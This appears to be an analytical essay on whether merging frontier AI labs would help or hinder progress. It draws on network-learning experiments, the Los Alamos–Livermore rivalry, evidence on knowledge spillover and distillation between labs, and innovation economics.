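*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's model with success rates for B of up to 70%, larger batches of trials and groups of up to 100. Fewer connections helped only when learning was very hard, with few researchers, small batches and two treatments of nearly equal quality. Otherwise they just slowed the group down. Some AI research may be that hard, since there are few frontier labs and a method that works well at scale can look barely better than the old one in a small test. But in the model, larger batches remove the benefit of fewer connections, and a merged lab could use its pooled compute to run larger tests. So Zollman's result is weaker support for keeping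 labs separate than it first appears.

Lazer and Friedman's *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* simulates people working on a complex problem, with the less successful imitating the more successful. Faster communication improved the group's results in the short run but worsened them in the long run. Good solutions spread quickly, but so did merely decent ones, and the group then explored less.

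*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) tested a similar idea on 144 students, who played a computer game in groups of six. Each player had 72 turns to develop a remedy for a virus by combining three ingredients at a time. The six starting ingredients allowed 56 combinations. One of these unlocked a new ingredient, A1, which led to A2 and A3, and another unlocked B1, which led to B2 and B3. A player needed both A3 and B3 to get beyond this third level.

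In twelve of the groups, all six players saw one another's results after every turn. Each of the other twelve began as three separate pairs, and for 36 turns players saw only their partner's results. After that, individual players made short visits to other pairs. Seven of these twelve groups found both A3 and B3, and all seven then combined them. None of the fully connected groups found both. They were ahead early on, but on average they produced their best remedy by turn 35 and then stopped improving, because switching to the other path meant accepting lower scores for a while.

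Separation did not guarantee variety. In three of the five paired groups that failed, all the pairs had happened to take the same path, so they had nothing to combine. Three AI labs with the same assumptions could easily do the same. Derex and Boyd also designed the game so that progress required combining two paths, and they made learning from others effortless. They expect an optimal level of connection outside the experiment, because small isolated groups also lose knowledge and invent more slowly. In *Divide and conquer*, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) likewise found that knowledge accumulated fastest at intermediate levels of separation.

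*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) reports the experiment closest to machine learning. In it, 180 data scientists chose which variables to include in a predictive model. One problem offered 14 variables, which allowed 16,384 possible models. Each of eight trials compared a group whose members could see the best solutions from the whole group with a group whose members could see only those of four neighbours. After the first round, the average solution was 69% better in the fully connected groups. By the end of the fifteenth round, the sparsely connected group had the better top solution in all eight trials, by 20% on average. The sparsely connected groups found the best possible model in four trials, while the fully connected groups never found it.

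Both kinds of group explored equally often, but the sparsely connected ones explored from more varied starting points. The rules of the game probably made this variety more important, because players could change their models only in small steps and the software undid any change that made a model worse. An AI lab, by contrast, can keep working on a new design it believes in despite a quarter of poor results.

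Other experiments point the opposite way. Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, ran 256 web-based experiments with groups of 16 and found that better-connected groups did better, even on a problem that should have favoured sparse connections. Derex and Boyd attribute this to the task, which let players jump to any point on the map they were searching, so a group could always leave a bad spot.

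*Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) offers an explanation more useful for comparing labs. In its simulation, people with different skills can either copy a colleague's solution or ask the colleague how to improve their own. Sparse networks did best when people mostly copied, and the best solutions found by groups that only copied were worse than those found by people working alone. When people mostly collaborated, the fully connected network did best.

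Rival labs mostly copy each other. A lab can see that a competitor's AI model is good and try to match it, but it can't ask the competitor's engineers to look at its own failed training run. Colleagues in a merged lab can look at each other's failed runs, which is an advantage of merging under this theoretical model. The merged lab would lose that advantage if its managers moved every team to whichever method was ahead.

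A merged lab could also keep some variety on purpose. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that stubborn individuals, noisy communication and sparse networks all help groups in the same way, by preserving different solutions for a while. A lab could keep three teams apart for six months and then bring them together. The separation would be hard to maintain when one team is clearly ahead and the others want its chips.

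These studies apply only loosely to AI labs. They keep the number of people fixed for a fair comparison, but they leave out most of the benefit of a merger because participants cannot pool resources for a bigger experiment. Participants can also copy each other without effort, while a lab that copies a rival has to work out which part of the rival's method matters and then use compute to reproduce it. Derex and Boyd add that separation should matter only if groups produce new ideas faster than the ideas spread between them. If labs learn each other's methods within weeks, they may have little more variety than the teams of one company.

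A mixed arrangement may do better than either extreme. In the model of *Learning Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments*, the best networks have a large, closely connected core and several small communities that make different choices and exchange information slowly with the core. For AI, that would suggest one big lab and a few small independent ones.

### Los Alamos and Livermore

The United States had one laboratory for designing nuclear weapons, Los Alamos, until 1952, when it founded a second in Livermore, California, to compete with the first. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) gives a favourable account of the result. Livermore had instructions to pursue different designs from those of Los Alamos. Its first few failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, but by 1955 its designs were succeeding. The two laboratories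 held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War, and the rivalry helped make thermonuclear warheads small enough for submarine missiles. It also exposed at least one bad idea, an x-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Livermore's management had let the project reach preliminary testing before Los Alamos showed that it was infeasible.

Los Alamos and Livermore were rivals. A Livermore scientist joked in the late 1980s that "The Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy", according to an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory. But their rivalry was more restricted than the one between AI companies. The government paid for both laboratories, and they shared the results of failed tests. Francis's thesis *Warhead politics* lists an informal rule against duplication among the things that shaped their strategies. Nuclear tests also showed clearly whose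 design worked. AI companies have no rule that pushes them towards different methods, and they don't routinely tell each other what failed.

No one tested what Los Alamos would have achieved with Livermore's budget. The National Academies committee relied on conversations with laboratory experts and its own members' experience, and it acknowledged that Los Alamos had run competing designs internally from the start. The second laboratory also brought in new people. Hacker (1993) found in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* that two leading officials dropped their doubts about a second laboratory partly because a group of young Berkeley physicists could staff a site that already existed. So the comparison is partly between one laboratory and two laboratories with more scientists in total.

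The rivalry between Los Alamos and Livermore probably didn't produce the hydrogen bomb sooner, although an article in the Washington Monthly says it did and attributes this view to historians. By Hacker's account, the breakthrough in the bomb's design came in March 1951, more than a year before Livermore opened, and the article says that Los Alamos ran the preparatory tests. The threat of a second laboratory may have hurried Los Alamos, but Livermore's own designs can't have sped up the bomb's development. The case for Livermore is much stronger for the decades of refinement that followed.

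### Zelenograd and Silicon Valley

The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey makes a broader argument against centralisation in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025). He contrasts Zelenograd, the Soviet Union's planned city for microelectronics, with Silicon Valley, where many companies could try their own ideas. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that central planners can manage standardised work but lack the local knowledge needed when the technology is uncertain. He applies the same distinction to Japan, whose car workers were 17% more productive than American ones by 1980, but whose companies stalled when the centre of innovation moved to software.

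If this is right, the best number of labs depends on what further progress in AI requires. A central project loses little if progress mostly requires larger versions of known methods, but it could lose a lot if progress requires new designs.

Zelenograd is weak evidence about the number of labs, though. The Soviet Union differed from California in its property law, prices, access to foreign technology and freedom to start a company, so the contrast can't isolate the effect of having one organisation. Frey's comparison of Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston, is better because both were in the United States. But both regions had many companies, and they differed in how hierarchical those companies were and how fiercely they competed. The comparison is therefore better evidence about how firms in a region work than about whether there should be one firm or several.

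Frey's evidence from AI is out of date. Frey noted that language models had grown 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 but still scored only about 5% on ARC, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar puzzles, while leaner approaches scored above 20%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of the test, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Language models overcame that limit with new training methods as well as more compute, so the result does not show that scale alone was enough.

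### Google's merger and the spread of reasoning models

In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. The events before the merger illustrate the value of an outside rival. OpenAI built its GPT models on the Transformer, which Google researchers had published in 2017. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had its own chatbot, LaMDA, but had not made it widely available. Having two strong research groups had not led Google to risk a wide release first. This was mostly a failure to release a product, however, since Google's researchers had made the underlying discovery.

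The merged group released its first Gemini models in December 2023 and remains one of the leading labs, so merging large research groups does not necessarily cripple them. Whether the merger made them faster is unknown, because ChatGPT changed Google's priorities and spending at the same time. Nobody can observe which ideas two separate groups would have pursued. Unlike a sole lab, Google DeepMind also still has competitors whose successes reveal what it has missed.

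Several labs have developed reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through many intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, as a preview in September 2024. Google followed in December, the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 and Anthropic in February. DeepSeek also published an account of its training method, whereas OpenAI had kept its own largely secret.

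The other labs may have followed quickly because they were already working on the same idea. In that case the overlap between labs, meaning the share of one lab's findings that another has made independently, was high, and a merger would have avoided many repeated experiments while losing few discoveries. Or OpenAI's release may have shown them that the approach was worth pursuing, in which case one lab's choice changed what the others did. Release dates fit both explanations. To tell which is right, an outsider would need the labs' internal records of when each team started and what it had already tried.

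## How fast knowledge passes between AI labs

Suppose lab A finds a better training method in January. Lab B starts using it in May, but would have found it in November without any help from A. The delay between the labs is four months, and spillover has saved B six months. Outsiders sometimes learn the January and May dates, usually long afterwards. Nobody can observe the November date, because B never had to discover the method itself, so spillover can only be measured indirectly.

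How much a merger adds depends largely on how long labs take to learn of each other's discoveries. Suppose three equal labs each make a third of the field's discoveries, without overlap, and each learns what the others have found after four months. Each lab then lacks the latest four months of two thirds of the field's work, or about 2.7 months of progress. A merger would provide that missing progress once, but afterwards the merged lab would learn no faster than the three did, apart from what it saves on duplicated work. If the delay were two years, the one-time gain would be 16 months.

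### Shared methods and secret ones

One way to look for secrets is to check whether some developers train better models than others with the same compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected the training compute and MMLU-Pro scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

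They then fitted a regression, an equation that predicts each model's score from its training compute, its developer and which of three periods it came out in. If later models beat earlier ones with the same compute and the same developer, the difference counts as progress that the whole field shares. If one developer's models regularly beat others from the same period with the same compute, the difference counts as that developer's secret sauce. The regression attributes any remaining difference to the individual model. It uses the log-odds of the scores, which stretch the scale near its ends, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%.

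In this equation, ten times the compute raises a model's log-odds by 0.79. Models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) scored 0.69 higher than otherwise similar models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). This gain is the shared progress, and matching it with compute alone would have taken 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by roughly 3.5 each year, well below Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold but inside its range.

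At the frontier, compute mattered much more than methods. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%. The best of the last period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85% and used about 5,000 times as much training compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to scale. The added compute alone would have produced a larger gain, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. Methods made a bigger difference to small models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, and shared and proprietary methods contributed about equally.

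Microsoft used its compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. But models from the same company differed almost as much as the developers did. After allowing for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Some of that spread is probably because some models were built for purposes other than answering exam questions. Even so, the spread is hard to reconcile with the idea that each company applies one secret recipe to all its models.

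The evidence is thin for the biggest labs. The estimated effects for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are barely larger than their standard errors, so the regression can't reliably distinguish these labs from small developers, let alone from each other. Taken at face value, the central estimates for those three and Google imply efficiency factors between about 6 and 13. That twofold spread is similar to the differences in chip count among the large American labs. A secret that doubled a lab's efficiency could therefore still decide which of them leads, even though scale explains most of the progress over time.

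The figure of 7.5 is fragile too. The same formula gives about 2 when applied to the coefficients that Mertens and colleagues report for the 122 models from major developers, and about 50 when applied to those for the larger half of those models.

Shared progress includes both spillover and methods that several labs discovered independently, and the two look the same in the data. The developer effect includes any help from "teacher models", so a company that trained on a rival's outputs would appear to have a good recipe of its own.

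The data stop in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, because Mertens and colleagues could not measure the compute those models use while answering. When they added the ten reasoning models they had, frontier progress looked less dependent on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. When they repeated the analysis on a test of hard mathematics problems, shared progress was 11 times instead of 7.5, and the spread within companies was 186 times instead of 41. They had to rely on a website's guesses about the training compute of the largest closed models, but dropping those models did not change the main result.

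### How far open-weight models lag behind

A simpler measure is the time a follower takes to match the leader. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on an index designed for comparisons over time. The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier models trailed by 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) and 95 days (Kimi K3) when their weights were released, so there is little trend in either direction.

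Other tests show somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI tracks a general index of capabilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of that index for hacking, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, compared the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

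| Ability | Source | Date | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Raschka | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| General | Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Length of tasks | Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Hacking | AISI | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking | Barry | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI warns that some of the hacking scores come from only a few tests. The shorter lags may also understate the real gap, since developers can tune a model to tests whose questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4–6 months on public ones and 8–10 months on private ones.

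All these lags run from one public release to another, and labs know things long before they release them. The lags also measure what a model can do, which is a poor guide to what its developer knows. The main reason is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation copies part of the stronger model's ability, so a lab can match a rival's scores without knowing what data, network design or training schedule produced them. If open-weight developers distil heavily, they are further behind in methods than their lag of three or four months suggests.

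Moonshot's Kimi K3 seems to fit this pattern. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged it at least four months behind the frontier and probably six. He thought it was further behind in pre-training than in post-training, the later stages that shape how a model works and answers. Distillation mostly helps with post-training.

Differences in compute bias the lag in the other direction. Most open-weight developers have far fewer chips than the leaders, and their models would be even worse if their methods were equally far behind. There is no good way to work out the net effect of the two biases. A delay in methods can still be converted into compute. If methods improve tenfold a year, a lab whose methods are four months old needs 2.2 times as much compute for the same result. Epoch AI's range for the rate of improvement is twofold to fiftyfold a year, which gives a factor between 1.3 and 3.7.

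The gaps between the largest closed labs are shorter, and they matter more for a merger of those labs. Epoch AI reported that in October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were level at 169 points on its general index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Open-weight models were on average eight points and four months behind, and at that rate three points is about six weeks. Google was closer to the frontier than at any time since February, but the gap had widened again by 11 November, when a new Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 174. Close scores don't prove that the labs were copying each other, since all three have huge amounts of compute and might have made the same discoveries independently.

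### Two secrets with dates

In March 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which showed that developers had been training models that were too large on too little data for the compute available. This was among the most useful results of its time, because any lab could use it to get a better model from the same chips. But people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew it, according to Buck and Anders in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), published by the AI safety group Redwood Research. So academics, smaller companies and forecasters learned far more from the paper than the leading labs did.

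Chinchilla looks like a case of high overlap, in which several labs paid for the same discovery. But Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so those two labs may not have learned it independently. The finding became public in March 2022, and there is no public record of how long either lab had known it before then.

The dates are better documented for OpenAI's reasoning models. The work existed under the name Q* by November 2023 at the latest, so Buck and Anders count ten months of secrecy before o1 came out. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) puts DeepSeek's R1 four months after o1. At least 14 months therefore passed between the discovery and the first widely available copy with published weights. For most of that time outsiders knew from press reports that a project called Q* existed, but no rival released anything similar until OpenAI had shown that it worked.

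Two pieces of hearsay bear on whether the other labs were already working on the idea. Buck and Anders heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies knew of its method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) repeats a secondhand claim that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. The first suggests that the announcement prompted the other labs to start. The second could mean the same, or it could mean that Anthropic had already done most of the work. If the two-week claim is true, Anthropic spent the months between o1 and its own release on training, testing and commercial decisions rather than on working out the method.

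### Two and a half months

Buck and Anders tried to estimate how many months of advance knowledge an insider's private information is worth. Buck works outside the labs but talks to their researchers all the time. They compared how much he would learn from taking a job at a frontier lab, with access to its private information, and from having a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise know some months later. His median guess was that the job would be as useful as a crystal ball that looks 2.5 months ahead. He asked some staff at AI companies, who gave similar answers, but he did not survey them systematically.

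Buck's estimate is one person's judgment, and it concerns information that helps make AI safe. Buck and Anders consider algorithms and network designs the least important part of that information. They care more about how labs train models to behave well, how they respond to warning signs and what unreleased models can do. A rival lab cares more about data mixtures, training settings and failed experiments, some of which may stay secret for years without affecting Buck's estimate.

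Buck also hears a lot of gossip, so the estimate starts from an unusually well-informed outsider. An employee learns the secrets of only one lab. Buck thinks a technical employee there is more than halfway, but not all the way, from his own level of knowledge to the chief executive's, because labs keep some information from their own staff. So 2.5 months is a weak guide for methods in general. It is most useful as evidence against each lab being years ahead of what outsiders understand, since well-connected people would probably have noticed a lead that large.

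### The ways knowledge travels

Knowledge used to pass between AI labs mainly through publication, which is how OpenAI got the Transformer from Google. The commercial stakes changed after ChatGPT. In *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, Albergotti (2024) reported that leading companies were asking employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing. When he asked the head of one major AI company about plans to publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. Anthropic said it would publish all its safety research but hold back findings about capabilities.

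Open publication now comes largely from labs that are behind. DeepSeek has published efficiency methods that any richer lab can use, and Epoch AI notes that the big labs still follow the academic literature. Putting a published method into practice can take much longer than reading about it. OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail in May 2020, and the first publicly announced model on a similar scale, from the Korean company Naver, came a year later. Rivals had the knowledge immediately, but they still needed chips and engineers who could run such a large training job.

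Employees who change labs bring knowledge that nobody writes down, such as which experiments failed and how to rescue a training run that goes wrong. Nobody seems to have published a good count of moves between frontier labs. Epoch AI observes that people move in both directions, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral and from poorer labs to richer ones. The richer labs pay more. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, and the gap is still about twofold after adjusting for living costs. When one lab hires from another, the new lab gains the employee's knowledge and the old lab keeps it too.

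Information can also spread between labs through rumour, without anyone changing jobs. Buck says that he often hears the best gossip about one AI company from friends at another, and that researchers occasionally tell him things that seem to be important proprietary information. A rumour rarely contains enough detail to copy a method, but a lab can use it to decide which of twenty ideas should get compute next.

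A released product gives similar guidance, with better evidence that something can be done. Once a lab knows that, it can justify spending heavily to do it. Epoch AI's best example is AlphaFold 2. DeepMind revealed in late 2020 that the system could predict protein shapes very accurately, but described its design only at a high level. Within seven months, a small academic team led by the University of Washington had a rival system, RoseTTAFold. It scored 80 on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90, and may have used about half the training compute. The demonstration and the high-level description were enough for the team to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, though the last ten points depended on details that DeepMind had not yet disclosed.

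Knowledge also passes between labs through their suppliers. Labs train models on environments, which are practice tasks with automatic grading, and buy many of them from outside companies. An environment contains a lot of know-how about what to teach a model, and the vendor has a strong incentive to sell it more than once. According to Interconnects, a newsletter by the researcher Nathan Lambert, the leading American labs pay huge sums for new environments, and followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. Lambert thinks people who focus on distillation overlook this route.

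### Distillation

Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about labs that distil a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave a longer list of seven Chinese labs. The counts below come from that report, as covered in The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

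| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May–July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May–July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | June–July |

Alibaba's total is more than nine times the combined figure for all three labs in February, although some of the rise may come from better detection. The Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic alleges another company, SenseTime, trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors, which would not have required access to Claude.

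The US government has backed the accusations. In September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), that named six companies and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. The claim about strategy goes further than the published evidence. The warning also lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but R1 first came out in January 2025, months before either of those models existed. The list can make sense only if it refers to later versions of DeepSeek's models.

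China has rejected the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The accusers compete with the accused, and only they can see their own logs. Tom's Hardware also cites a report of transfer in the other direction, in which the American lab Thinking Machines used a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate some early training data for its Inkling model.

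How much a lab gains from distillation depends on the size of its own model. DeepSeek trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples from R1, or some 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Epoch AI compares the results on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics (MATH) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
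| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of its mathematics score but lost more than half of its science score. Compression therefore preserves a narrow skill much better than broad knowledge, and a trailing lab that reports mainly mathematics scores can look closer to the leader than it is.

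Data is unlikely to be the constraint. If an exchange has about 10,000 tokens, as Lambert suggests, MiniMax alone could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude by February 2026, 25 times what DeepSeek used for those models. Training and access to the leader's models are harder limits. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually needs a lot of its own trial and error, so the follower still has to build or buy environments and pay for that training. The leader can also restrict its best models to chosen customers or not release them.

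### How labs with little compute keep up

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai together. By Epoch AI's count, 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Yet the trailing labs stay within months of the frontier. Epoch AI considers three ways they might do it and asks whether each one helps poor labs more than rich ones. A method that helped both equally would not narrow a tenfold gap in effective compute.

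Epoch AI concludes that if either rich labs or followers have an advantage in inventing better methods, it is the rich labs. OpenAI and Google, two of the richest, produced most of the famous advances, including Transformer-based language models and reasoning models. Testing ideas takes compute, and some ideas help only at large scale. Followers could still invent better methods, because a shortage of compute gives them a reason to try risky ideas for saving it, while a lab about to start an enormous training run has more to lose from an untested change.

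Labs with less money could copy their rivals' methods instead, which would save some of the cost of the original research. But even a lab that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving its own models in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments and other development than on final training runs, so copying has not removed their need for research. Rich labs can copy too, most easily from competitors that publish their weights.

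Distillation is the one route that clearly helps the follower more, because a lab at the frontier has no stronger outside model to learn from. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes up for a several-fold shortage of compute but not a tenfold one. It acknowledges that the evidence is patchy. The evidence consists of a few benchmark comparisons, one open model that matched its rivals with a sixth of the data, and guesses about how small OpenAI's "mini" models are.

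This changes what we can infer from the open-weight lag about a merger of the American labs. Chinese followers are short of chips as well as information, and distillation hides part of both shortages. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have similar amounts of compute, so each can use a method at full scale once it learns it. The delay between them is mostly the time needed to hear of the method, reproduce it and train a model. That took three to five months from the first release of reasoning models, which were conspicuous. A minor efficiency trick that leaves no trace in the product could take much longer to spread, and a rival might never notice it.

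### Whether secrecy will grow

In the short run, competition makes it harder for labs to keep secret what their models can do. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and Buck and Anders doubt that it could wait that long to release a leading model now. Once a model is released, rivals can study, query and imitate it.

They expect this to reverse if one lab gets well ahead by having AI systems do much of its research. A lab with a secure lead has less need to sell its newest model, and if it uses the model only internally, rivals can't distil its outputs or learn from the product. Less might also spread through gossip, since fewer people would need to understand each discovery. A lab can't hire away a competitor's AI researcher as it can a human one, though stealing the model weights would have much the same effect. Regulation may force some disclosure.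 California already requires companies to report every three months on the risks of models they use internally, but these reports need not reveal methods.

The same delay would also leave the follower further behind if AI sped up research. If research went four times as fast, a four-month lag would contain 16 months of progress at the old pace. With methods improving tenfold a year at that old pace, the follower would need about 22 times the leader's compute to match it, instead of 2.2 times.

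Faster research could also shorten the delay, since a follower with capable AI researchers of its own could rediscover a withheld method sooner. This would help a follower with as many chips as the leader far more than a follower with a tenth as many, which could run only a tenth as many AI researchers.

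## How rivalry and leakage change the incentive to do research

When rivals pick up a lab's methods within months, the lab's spending on research also helps its competitors, so it might do less research. But a lab with close rivals has a strong reason to do more, because it loses customers when it falls behind. A merger would remove both pressures, so its effect on research depends on which was stronger.

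### Schumpeter and Arrow

The economist Joseph Schumpeter made the classic case for large firms in 1943. A company pays for research before earning anything from it, and recovers the money only if it can charge more than the cost of production for a while. If competitors copy the result immediately, the price falls to that cost and the research loses money. Schumpeter also thought that competition leaves firms with too little money for research. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) points out that this second argument assumes firms can't borrow or find investors. The leading AI labs have found plenty of investors, so only the argument about copying matters much for them.

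The best-known reply is Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), which compares what an invention would add to the profits of a monopolist and of an inventor in a competitive industry. The monopolist already earns well from the old technology, so part of what it earns from the new one only replaces existing profit, while the other inventor has no such profit to lose.

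Suppose each unit of a product costs $60 to make, and the number of buyers is 100 minus the price in dollars. An invention cuts the cost to $50. In a competitive industry the price is $60 and 40 people buy, so the inventor can charge producers a royalty of $10 a unit and earn $400. A monopolist earns $400 before the invention (20 units at $80) and $625 after it (25 units at $75), so it gains only $225. If the invention cuts the cost to $10 instead, the inventor earns $2,025 and the monopolist gains $1,625. The monopolist always has the weaker incentive, but the proportional difference is largest for small improvements.

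This comparison assumes that the inventor can collect the full royalty. Arrow acknowledged that a monopolist may keep more of the value of its inventions, and called this the only ground for expecting monopoly to give better incentives. In the example, the competitive inventor must keep at least 56% of the reward to have the stronger incentive to make the small improvement, and at least 80% for the large one. So the case for a monopoly is strongest for breakthroughs that are easy to copy. Reasoning models may be an example, since DeepSeek matched OpenAI's within four months of its release.

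Arrow also used "monopoly" to mean a firm that no competitor can challenge. He considered a temporary leader that newcomers can overtake to be closer to competition. OpenAI was such a leader in 2023, whereas a centralised project with a legal ban on competitors would be a monopoly in Arrow's sense.

Two later arguments favour the monopolist. Griffith and Van Reenen describe one by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery, who considered a monopolist facing a possible newcomer. In the example, suppose either firm can buy the invention that cuts the cost to $50. If the newcomer buys it and the two firms then compete by choosing how much to produce, the newcomer earns $400 and the old monopolist $100. If the monopolist buys the invention, its profit is $625. The invention is therefore worth $525 to the monopolist and $400 to the newcomer. This argument would apply to a single American lab that feared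 Chinese competition, but not to a single world lab.

The other argument concerns new products rather than cheaper production. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can have more reason than a firm with competitors to introduce a new product alongside the old one, because a monopolist that sells both can stop them from undercutting each other. In the paper's main model, this happens when the new product is better than the old one. AI labs mostly compete by releasing better models, so this case may fit them better than Arrow's.

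Arrow's calculation also assumes an owner who wants profit. A government project might not sell anything, and Arrow himself concluded that private firms do too little research even under competition, so governments or other non-profit bodies would have to finance some of it. But a government has to motivate its developer in some other way. In a comment printed with Arrow's paper, C. J. Hitch of RAND described how the US military bought aircraft. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes at their own expense and the winner got the production contract. Later the Air Force chose a winner from drawings and paid its development costs, which encouraged optimistic promises and left the winner with no competitor. Hitch noted that the official reason for the change was much higher development costs, and a frontier AI lab is also expensive.

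### The inverted-U

If competition both encourages and discourages research, there may be an intermediate level at which firms innovate most. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) looked for such a level in data on 311 London-listed companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition as 1 minus the industry's profit margin, so an industry with a 10% margin scores 0.9.

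Across 354 observations, each covering one industry in one year, innovation rose with competition until the competition score reached about 0.95, a margin of 5%, and then fell. About half of the observations were on each side of the peak. Successful innovation can itself raise a company's margins, which would distort the result. To address this, Aghion and colleagues also used changes in competition that came from British privatisations, the European single market and rulings by the competition authority, and they found a curve of the same shape.

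In one model, the effect of competition on research depends on how close firms are in technology. Two firms with equally good technology earn little because they undercut each other, so either gains a lot by getting ahead, and more competition strengthens this incentive. If one firm is already ahead, the follower's research can only bring it level. Competition makes being level less profitable, so the follower does less research. When competition is weak, firms are level most of the time, so more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is intense, one firm is usually ahead, so more competition slows innovation down.

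The model also includes leakage, since the follower sometimes copies the leader without doing any research. Easier copying makes getting ahead less valuable, but it also brings the firms level more often, and level firms have the strongest reason to innovate. This raises the highest rate of innovation that the industry can reach. The result suggests that leakage between AI labs could speed progress, but it relies on an assumption that is unrealistic for leading AI labs, which keep doing research when they are ahead. In the model, a firm that is one step ahead does no research, because any further step would let the follower copy the previous one.

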